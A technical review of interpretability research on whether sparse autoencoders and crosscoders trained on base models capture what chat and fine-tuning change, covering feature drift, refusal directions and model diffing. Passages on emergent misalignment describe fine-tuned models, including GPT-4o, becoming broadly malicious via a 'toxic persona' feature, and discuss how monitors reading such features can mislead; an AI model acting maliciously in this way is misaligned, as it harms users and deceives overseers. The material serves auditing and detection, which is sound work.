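### Reuse, adapt or retrain

No published threshold separates an SAE that transfers from one that doesn't. A developer with a base SAE and a new chat model can still reach a sensible decision in an afternoon:

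1. **Compare the activations first.** Run both models on the same text and compute the cosine similarity at the SAE's layer. A value near Mistral's 0.96 is encouraging, and one near Gemma's 0.67 suggests that the SAE will fail.
2. **Splice on the right text.** Use the chat format, real prompts and the chat model's own responses. Report ordinary tokens and special tokens separately, because an average over both can be misleading in either direction. Measure how far the chat model's predictions move, as well as the loss.
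3. **Look at L0 and explained variance together.** If both are close to their values on the base model, and the predictions barely move, reuse the SAE. Negative explained variance, a several-fold rise in L0 or a crowd of newly active features rules that out.
4. **Try a short adaptation if the fit is middling.** A few million tokens were enough for Mistral and Qwen. Conversations are probably better training text than web pages for this purpose. Check the labels of any important features again afterwards.
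5. **Retrain if adaptation falls short.** Train on separate conversations, and keep the chat markers in.

The intended use can matter more than these results. A base SAE with a good fit is probably adequate for tracking topics or languages. A refusal monitor needs a direct test on the features it will read, even if the overall scores are excellent. A base SAE is the wrong tool for finding features that post-training created, however well it reconstructs activations. A crosscoder, which learns from both models at once, is a better starting point.

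## Whether the same features activate in the same places

A base model's SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations accurately even if the two models use its dictionary differently. Suppose both models process "Please send me the file". The base model might activate features for politeness and documents, and the chat model features for requests and obligations. If all four features are in the dictionary, the reconstruction is accurate in both cases. A monitor would still give different readings for the two models, because its readings depend on which features are active and how strongly.

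In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that post-training mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, and seldom needs new ones. They call this kind of change feature drift. Kissane and colleagues had attributed the success of SAE transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations, and feature drift is meant to explain the cases where the activations are not similar.

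### Reconstruction at three depths

Galichin and colleagues first repeated the transfer test on more models and layers. They trained SAEs on six base models, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of mostly web text. Each SAE had 65,536 features, of which only the 100 strongest were active on each token.

| Model | Layers | "Early" | "Middle" | "Late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
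| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 15 | 24 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11 | 18 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 14 | 21 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 10 | 15 | 21 |

The study gives these depths as about 35%, 55% and 75%. If the middle runs from 30% to 70%, all the layers it calls early are middle layers, and so are the "late" layers of both Gemma models. Only four of the 18 layers are in the last 30%, and the deepest is at 82%. The study therefore tests the middle of the network well but the end only to a limited extent.

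Changing the text affected reconstruction more than changing the model did. On the base models, unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers switched from web text to chat conversations. It rose another 2–3 points when they ran the same kind of conversations through the chat model instead of the base model. Reconstruction did not collapse at any of the three depths.

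For comparison, they also trained SAEs directly on the chat models, using 0.5 billion tokens of conversations. The transferred SAEs left about 9 points more variance unexplained than the chat-trained ones. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference in training text, since conversations were harder for the base SAEs to reconstruct even on the base models.

The Qwen models were an exception and showed hardly any loss from either switch. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base models were already trained on a lot of conversation during pretraining. If so, they are not a clean baseline for studying how a model becomes an assistant, which complicates the large amount of post-training research that uses Qwen.

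### Two ratios

The researchers looked for drift by running each base model and its chat version on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama. They kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Across the six models, the median share of tokens kept was 13.0% at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer.

The middle layer had the most divergent tokens, the opposite of what the late-layer view predicts. The differences are modest, and the late layers tested come before the region where Zhao and colleagues saw the sharpest change in OLMo 2. Still, change does not increase steadily with depth in these models between roughly a third and three-quarters of the way up.

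On the divergent tokens, the researchers computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

with numerator and denominator each averaged over tokens. If the dictionary could describe only what the two activations have in common, the SAE would miss the whole difference between them, and the ratio would be 1 or more. The measured values were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary does capture part of what post-training changed.

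The SAE may not capture all of the difference. If it reconstructed everything else perfectly, a ratio of 0.5 would mean that it missed half of the squared difference. The share it missed is probably smaller, because ordinary reconstruction error accounts for some of the numerator, but the ratio is still consistent with a sizeable new component.

The token filter also makes a low ratio easy to get. Suppose both activations have length 1 and the SAE's squared error is always 0.15:

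| Cosine similarity of the two models | Squared distance | Explained ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 3.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The SAE is equally accurate in all three rows. Keeping only tokens with a similarity below 0.9 removes the first row, and the remaining ratios are in about the range that Galichin and colleagues report.

Their second measure, the intersection ratio, asks whether the same features are active:

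$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|},$$

where $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of features active on a token in each model. If each model has 100 active features and they share 30, there are 170 different features in all, and the ratio is 30/170, or 0.18. The measured values ran from 0.1 to 0.5, which corresponds to between 18 and 67 shared features out of 100. Two random sets of 100 from this dictionary would usually share none.

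On these tokens, the two models share many active features but also differ in many. Galichin and colleagues argue that the low overlap must reflect a real reallocation of features, because the SAEs reconstruct chat activations well. But they measured reconstruction as an average over all tokens, and on web text at least five-sixths of tokens passed the similarity threshold. An SAE could therefore do much worse on the divergent tokens without changing that average much.

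### How much overlap to expect without training

An overlap of 0.1 to 0.5 sounds low, but some of the shortfall would appear in almost any comparison.

The filter selects the tokens that changed most, and Galichin and colleagues don't report overlap for the others, so their range describes the most affected text rather than the models' typical behaviour. If, for example, 15% of tokens had an overlap of 0.3 and the rest had 0.9, the average over all tokens would be 0.81. Conversations might show more drift than web text, since Wolfram and Schein found that Gemma's late layers diverged on instructions but not on web pages.

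The SAEs' selection rule, TopK, adds to the turnover. It keeps only the $k$ strongest features, so a tiny change in score can remove one feature and let in another. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in five public pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models. Setting one active feature to zero changed the selection at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and reducing the feature by a tenth changed it in 19–25%.

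The features at the cutoff are weak ones. In Li's SAEs, the cutoff was 6–15% of the highest score on the same token. The intersection ratio counts them as heavily as the strongest feature. Suppose two models share 30 features of strength 5, and each also has 70 of strength 0.5 that the other lacks. The intersection ratio is 0.18. An alternative that takes strength into account is

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(f_i, f'_i)}{\sum_i \max(f_i, f'_i)} = \frac{150}{150 + 35 + 35} \approx 0.68,$$

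where $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are feature $i$'s strengths in the two models. The same pair of activations looks mostly different on one measure and mostly alike on the other.

But swaps at the cutoff can't easily explain the lowest values. With 16 active features, one swap lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.88. With 100, about a third of the features have to change before the overlap falls to 0.5, and more than four-fifths before it falls to 0.1.

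What counts as a feature is also partly arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, and that longer training does not fix this. An older design using ReLU and a sparsity penalty is far more stable but explains less variance. Galichin and colleagues used one SAE for both models, so a change of seed cannot have lowered the overlap they measured. But if another seed would have divided the same concept differently, we may learn little about the model from a swap between two closely related features.

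The most useful baseline comes from models that had no further training at all. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, took 1,000 prompts, altered each one while keeping a target phrase intact, and compared the features active on the phrase's last token. Averaged over 27 SAEs from eight models, the overlap with the original prompt was:

| Change to the prompt | Overlap of active features |
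|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.38 |
| Distracting instruction in front | 0.36 |
| Request to restate or answer the text | 0.39 |
| Format wrapper, such as "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 |
| One word replaced by a similar one | 0.78 |

Adding an irrelevant sentence can evidently replace as many of a model's active features as post-training does on the tokens it affects most. The two studies used different kinds of SAE, and Mei and Ma did not filter tokens by similarity, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Even so, the comparison suggests that an overlap of 0.3 is weak evidence that post-training has given old features new roles. The chat model may process a web page somewhat as the base model would if the page came with an extra line of context.

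A better control would be to run the base model alone on the same tokens in two different contexts and keep the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.9. If the overlap between base and chat models were clearly lower than the overlap within these pairs, post-training would have an effect that a change of context does not.

### Refusal

Refusal is a harder test for feature drift, because chat models learn to decline harmful requests in post-training. Earlier work had found a single direction in chat models' activations that is closely tied to refusal. Galichin and colleagues asked how much of this direction they could rebuild from the base model's SAE features, using layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

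They selected the features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model, combined them to match the refusal direction as closely as possible, and then did the same with features selected in the base model:

| Number of features | Selected in chat model | Selected in base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The figures are cosine similarities with the refusal direction. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the best combination of 64 random directions would reach about 0.17. A similarity of 0.51 is well above chance, but it means the 64 base features account for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The rest could come from other base features or from something post-training created.

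Only 5 of the 64 features selected in the chat model were also among the base model's 64. In behavioural tests, the direction rebuilt from the chat model's features strongly influenced whether the model refused, while the one rebuilt from the base model's features had much less influence. Existing features therefore seem to form a working part of the refusal mechanism, but most of them were not the ones that stood out on harmful requests before post-training.

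Some of this difference may come from the prompts. The chat model received each request inside its usual chat markers, while the base model received plain text followed by a line break. Mei and Ma found that a format wrapper alone can replace many active features. Running both models on the same formatted text would show how much of the difference comes from training.

All six chat models in the study combine SFT with some form of preference tuning, so the results can't show which of the two made the refusal features drift.

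### Closer to the output

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at a layer much nearer the end of the model. They trained SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B went through SFT, so the comparison does not involve RLHF.

The researchers trained one SAE on the base model and another on the tuned model at each of six layers, with identical settings, and spliced both into the tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs had almost the same effect on the tuned model's loss. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raised the loss more. The difference at layer 27 was also large when the tuned model was writing answers to instructions, while the base SAE still mostly worked at the shallower layers.

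This is close to what the late-layer view predicts for SFT. Dream-7B has 28 layers, so layer 23 is about 82% of the way through the model, the same depth as the deepest layer studied in *Feature Drift*. Base SAEs still worked at that depth in both studies. In OLMo 2, similarity began to drop sharply after about 87% of the depth. The three results suggest that SFT's most distinctive changes may be confined to the last few layers, although no one has tested all of these measures on the same model.

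Part of the jump at layer 27 may come from the layer's position. An error introduced there goes almost straight to the readout, with no later layers to reduce it, so a poor fit raises the loss more than it would at layer 14. Loss is also a rough measure of fit in the early layers, as it was in Qwen, because splicing an SAE into them sometimes lowered the loss.

*DLM-Scope* also measures explained variance against the activations' squared length, without first subtracting their average. An SAE can therefore score higher than under the usual definition by reproducing a large constant component. The paper does not compare which features were active in the base and tuned models, so the same SAE could reconstruct layer 14 activations well in both even if the active features differed substantially.

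### One dictionary through reinforcement learning

Comparing two finished models shows how far features have drifted, but not when or why. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already a chat model, on mathematics problems with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. The reward checked answers, so this is RLVR, not RLHF.

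Separate SAEs for each checkpoint would have numbered their features differently, which would have made them hard to match. Du and colleagues therefore pooled activations from all the checkpoints, trained one SAE on the pool, and froze it. Feature 4974 then meant the same direction throughout. They defined a feature's drift as the change in its average strength from the first checkpoint to the last:

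$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(\text{end}) - \bar a_f(\text{start}).$$

They measured it on the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Drift grew towards the output:

| Layer (of 28) | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift of any feature | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The maximum at layer 27 was more than four times that at layer 13. The order of the layers is more reliable than the sizes, because the paper elsewhere gives drifts of 0.2 to 0.8 for individual features and does not explain the difference in scale. The comparison was also made just before the reply begins, a position that favours late layers.

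At layer 27, the overlap between the features active at the start and at the end of training was 0.716. Du and colleagues call this roughly 28% turnover, but with 32 active features, about 27 stayed and 5 were replaced, or 17%. The overlap is far higher than the 0.1–0.5 range for base and chat models, partly because Du and colleagues did not select the tokens that had changed most.

#### What grew with the reward

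Much of the growth was in features for formatting. The ones that strengthened most responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Features for connecting phrases and for the people, objects and units in a problem weakened. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

The strength of several formatting features correlated closely with the reward. The correlation was 0.93 for a paragraph-break feature, and 0.92 and 0.84 for two features for steps in a solution. High correlations are expected here because reward and feature strength both mostly rose during training, and any two rising curves will be strongly correlated.

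The better evidence is an intervention. On about 120 problems, the researchers added the strengthened features' directions to the starting model's activations:

| | Correct, in required format | Correct, any format | Used required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| With directions added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

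The reward counted an answer as correct only if the model had marked it in a particular way. In this short run, the model mostly learned to mark its answers that way, and adding a few existing directions near the output had the same effect. When correct answers in any format were counted, accuracy rose by only 3 points after training and 6 points with the directions added, both within the margin of error.

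The result supports the late-layer view for this run, but it may be due as much to the reward used as to reinforcement learning in general. A reward for correct format will strengthen features for format. People also prefer some kinds of presentation, but their preferences depend on much else. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the model had improved in more than format, with correct answers in any format rising from 30.0% to 40.8%.

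Du and colleagues also found a group of features that arithmetic seemed to depend on. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features had little effect. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the starting model recovered only 6 of the about 34 points gained through training. As the models worked through a solution, these features stayed active in the trained model but faded in the starting model. Measuring only the last token of the prompt would miss this kind of drift.

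Worked examples in the prompt had a partly similar effect to training. They changed the features in a way that had a correlation of 0.46 with the change from reinforcement learning. They raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% reached with training, but on harder problems accuracy reached only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training. This again suggests that some of the apparently lasting change in features resembles the effect of a different context.

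#### What a fixed dictionary misses

The SAE left 52% of the variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. It cannot detect changes in the unexplained part, and its dictionary may omit features that appear on few prompts.

Gradual changes in a feature's direction are also hard to see. If reinforcement learning rotated a feature by 30 degrees, the original entry would still register 87% of its strength, so the feature would appear slightly weaker. The new component, which accounts for a quarter of the squared length, would have no entry of its own.

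Unlike a base SAE, a dictionary trained on the pooled checkpoints could include a strong new feature created by training, which would appear as an entry that was inactive at the first checkpoint. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic test, with features known in advance, of whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results. Crosscoders are better suited to that question, and in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* they assigned most features to both the base and the post-trained model.

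### Personas and backtracking in base models

If post-training mostly reuses features, some behaviours that seem new in a post-trained model should have precursors in the base model, and three studies have found such precursors.

The most detailed study concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves maliciously in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on text from its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the chat model on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and looked for features that had become more active on 44 unrelated prompts.

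One SAE feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model in the study. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Since the SAE had learned the feature from pretraining text, the fine-tuning cannot have created it. The same direction in the same layer became more active after fine-tuning, which is a clear case of feature drift.

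The search could not have found a new feature, though, because the SAE was trained before the fine-tuning. The feature analysis also covers only SFT. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers made OpenAI's o3-mini misaligned too, but that finding is about the model's behaviour and does not show that the same feature was responsible.

The ordinary assistant persona also seems to have precursors in the base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction associated with a chat model's default character. The researchers extracted it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base models, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The base models tended to continue as helpful kinds of people. The researchers conclude that the direction comes mainly from human characters in the pretraining data and picks up further associations, such as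 being an AI, in post-training.

In one reasoning model, the direction stayed but its effect changed. Reasoning models often backtrack, dropping one approach and trying another, usually with a word like "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, a form of SFT. They ran the base and reasoning models on the same solutions. For each model, they took the average activation shortly before the text backtracked and subtracted the overall average.

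At layer 10 of 32, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack more. The base direction did not directly raise the score of "wait" or "but", so it did more than make a particular word more likely.

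Both models read the same text, which would make their directions somewhat similar regardless of training. The direction is also an average difference, not an SAE feature, and it was present on many tokens that were not followed by backtracking. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals behind backtracking.

Even so, the result suggests a change that an overlap ratio would not detect. The base model already represents something that tends to come before backtracking, but the later layers of the reasoning model respond to it differently. A monitor reading the corresponding direction at layer 10 could therefore give similar values in both models when only the reasoning model is about to backtrack.

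## Searching for features that chat training adds

An SAE trained on the base model can't show whether post-training creates new features. It has no latent for a new feature, such as a direction that marks a question as being about the assistant itself, so the feature adds to the reconstruction error. That error looks the same as the error from old features that fit slightly worse.

Searching for new features takes a dictionary trained on both models, or on the difference between them.

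### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It takes the activations of both models at the same layer and token, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, and computes a single list of feature strengths:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big).$$

Each feature has one strength but two directions, and the crosscoder uses one to rebuild each model's activation:

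$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The original version minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

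The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature. The norm test puts them on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its directions in the base and chat models have equal length, and 1 if its base direction has length zero. Researchers usually call a feature base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9. A feature whose direction is twice as long in the chat model scores 0.75, so it gets no label.

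A base direction of length zero looks like good evidence that post-training created the feature. Unfortunately, the sparsity penalty can also produce one.

### Two kinds of false discovery

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the crosscoder can label a feature chat-only when the base model has it too.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with its strength fixed at 1 contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation and 0.9 to the base model's, along the same direction, and $\mu = 2$. Giving the base direction its correct length of 0.9 would remove 0.81 of squared error but add 1.8 of penalty, so its best length is zero. The chat direction ends up with length 2. The feature therefore scores 1 on the norm test, even though its contribution to the base model is 30% of its contribution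 to the chat model. The missing 0.9 units become part of the base model's reconstruction error.

The second, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. Suppose both models represent politeness by the same direction of length 1. A single shared feature with strength $\alpha$ has a penalty of $\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, both with strength $\alpha$, have a total penalty of $\alpha(1 + 0) + \alpha(0 + 1) = 2\alpha$. The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss does not favor the shared version.

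Splitting can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose both models activate a politeness feature on greetings, but only the chat model does so on requests and only the base model does so on formal letters. An accurate dictionary needs three entries: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. Two entries, one for each model, can represent the same activations with the same sparsity penalty.

### Latent scaling

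To catch these mistakes, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how large a multiple of its chat direction best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f(x_i)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

They calculate $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both.

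Applying the calculation to the two parts of the activation separately shows what went wrong. A high ratio in the reconstruction error indicates shrinkage, and in the example above it would be $0.9/3 = 0.3$. A high ratio in the reconstruction itself indicates decoupling, because other features reconstruct the same concept in the base model. For the split politeness feature, this ratio would be 1 if both models always activated it together. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

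A feature can pass these cutoffs even if it is partly present in the base model. A ratio of 0.4 could mean that the base model has the feature at 40% strength everywhere, or at full strength on 40% of the tokens where the chat model activates it.

### How many chat-only features survive

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26, using web text and conversations. They trained one crosscoder with the original L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction, so training is less likely to shrink one to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the split feature would take up two of the limited active places instead of one.

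Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token:

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were clearly false positives, compared with one of the 134 from BatchTopK. Those 134 make up 0.2% of the dictionary, but the count depends on the cutoff. With BatchTopK, 301 features had ratios below 0.2, and 979, still only 1.3% of the dictionary, had ratios below 0.4.

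The drop in base-only features, from 1,437 to 5, suggests that chat training removed almost nothing at this layer. But BatchTopK may undercount features found in only one model. The researchers note that it favors a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. They tried a variant without this bias and got more chat-only features. However, decoupling also increased, and the variant did not find more features that were truly chat-specific.

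A shared feature can still have different directions in the base and chat models, because the norm test compares only lengths, not angles. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat directions. The other 39% differed by at least about 26 degrees. Some of that difference may be noise in how the crosscoder learned rarely active features, but a probe built on the base direction could still lose accuracy on a feature classified as shared.

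Other pairs of models gave a similar picture:

| Before → after training | BatchTopK | L1 | Share of L1 features with a ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base → chat | 97 | 2,442 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base → chat | 17 | 1,844 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat → medical | 0 | 246 | 96% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning → more reinforcement learning | 0 | 59 | 98% |

The two middle columns count features that appear only in the later model. The zero for reinforcement learning is interesting because this comparison isolates that stage. But that stage trained reasoning rather than human preferences, and the starting model had already learned to reason.

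### What the surviving features do

The chat-only features from Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to connect with an assistant's behaviour. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation strength reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but 16 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to false statements by the user, missing information, or requests for a summary or a particular response length.

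Several of these features concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotypes about groups of people. The researchers strengthened each while the chat model answered "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-request feature, the model first declined on the grounds that cheesemaking requires special knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, at five times the strength, it first warned against generalizing about people. In both cases it then discussed making cheese.

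Minder and colleagues measured how much of the chat model's behaviour these features account for. They ran the chat model's remaining layers on the base model's layer-13 activations, then added crosscoder features and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the normal chat model. Replacing everything the crosscoder could describe closed 59% of the KL divergence gap over whole responses, and 78% over the second to tenth tokens.

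They ranked a smaller set of 3,176 BatchTopK features by the norm test. Adding the top half closed 50% of the early-token gap, while adding the bottom half closed 6%, so the ranking does identify features that matter. But the top half contains 1,588 features, far more than the 134 labelled chat-only, so new features can't account for the whole 50%. All layers after 13 also came from the chat model, so the test measures only the part of chat behaviour that depends on changes in the first half of the network.

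The crosscoder also missed a lot. Over whole responses, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap between the base and chat models than the crosscoder's features did, although the features did much better than the error early in the response. That error could contain new features, just as a base SAE's error could.

Chat markers account for much of the difference between the two models. About 40% of the chat-only features were mostly active on these special tokens. Using the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the top 1,588 features. Kissane and colleagues independently trained an L1 crosscoder without the chat format and found only 265 chat-only features at the same layer, though its smaller dictionary may also have contributed.

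Even a feature that passes every test may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature created by chat training from an existing one that now activates in different contexts (feature drift). Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), and in 60% of these pairs, the two features mostly activated in different contexts. So 134 is better read as the number of features whose use is specific to the chat model, some of which may have existed before chat training.

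### Training on the difference

A more direct approach is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an SAE on the difference. Whatever the two activations share cancels out, so all of the SAE's features can describe what changed. Jacob and Santiago trained an SAE this way in *SAE on activation differences*, with about 18,000 features, again at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

They looked for tokens where the base and chat models' predictions differed most and estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference. In one example, a user asked for help with an inappropriate phrase. At one point in the chat model's reply, the base model gave a closing quotation mark a probability of 99%, while the chat model wrote "you" and went on to refuse. Adding one feature to the base model halved the divergence between the two models' predictions.

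Another feature seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers, then had it complete an offer to help with "any questions". The hybrid added the phrase in 42% of 1,000 attempts, but in only 2% when they strengthened the feature. They also found features for roleplay and for expressing uncertainty. The findings come from a two-week project, and the researchers describe them as preliminary.

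A difference SAE is good at finding changes but doesn't show whether a feature is new. If an old feature rises from strength 1 to strength 3, the difference is 2 units along its direction. A new feature with strength 2 along the same direction produces the same difference. Crosscoders keep both activations, so they at least have the information needed to separate these cases.

### Reserving space for differences

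Crosscoders usually learn shared features first, because these reduce the error in both models. To counter this bias, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The direction in B of a feature reserved for A is fixed at length zero, so the feature can't help rebuild B's activations.

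The researchers tested the dedicated crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it usually also produced more false positives. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature can be worse than checking a false positive.

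In a test on real models, the dedicated crosscoder compared middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen. A standard crosscoder found only one broad pro-China feature. Strengthening or weakening the features changed the models' answers as expected.

This method can't measure how many features chat training adds, because the researchers choose the number of reserved dictionary entries before training the crosscoder. If they reserve 5% of the dictionary, training will push the crosscoder to fill that share even when the models hardly differ. The study also compared models from different developers, which differ in far more than post-training.

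Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tackle the opposite problem: two models that are almost identical. Narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on a single topic or behaviour, may change activations so little that a crosscoder gains almost nothing by describing the change. They make three modifications:

- An extra term in the loss rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two activations.
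- Only the non-shared 80% of the dictionary may make that prediction, so shared features can't absorb the change.
- The training text includes 200,000 prompts, half answered by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process all of it, which makes their differences easier to detect.

If $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the non-shared features, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{orig}})\, z_\Delta\big\|^2,$$

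where the columns of the two $W$ matrices are the feature directions in each model.

The researchers tried it on ten fine-tuned models. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, two had learned false facts, one played a game in which it had to hide a word, and one preferred cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they checked the three most model-specific features by adding and subtracting them and by reading the text that activated them most.

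Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models. The next best method, which reserves a set of features as shared, succeeded in six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features succeeded in four or five, depending on whether one uses the paper's tally or its list of successes, and one with 400 succeeded in four.

A failure to find any relevant feature is a false negative, though Kassem and colleagues call it a false positive. Their check for actual false positives is more convincing. When they ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found no spurious differences. Every non-shared feature had almost equal lengths in both copies, with one copy's share of the total length between 0.492 and 0.506.

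Many of these features may not be new, though. Adding the main misalignment feature to the original model made it misaligned too, so its later layers could already respond to that direction, as with the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning may have increased the model's use of the direction rather than created it.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is an easy test

Finding a feature in all ten models is less impressive given how visible the effects of narrow fine-tuning can be. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues studied 33 models from the same four families of experiment in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

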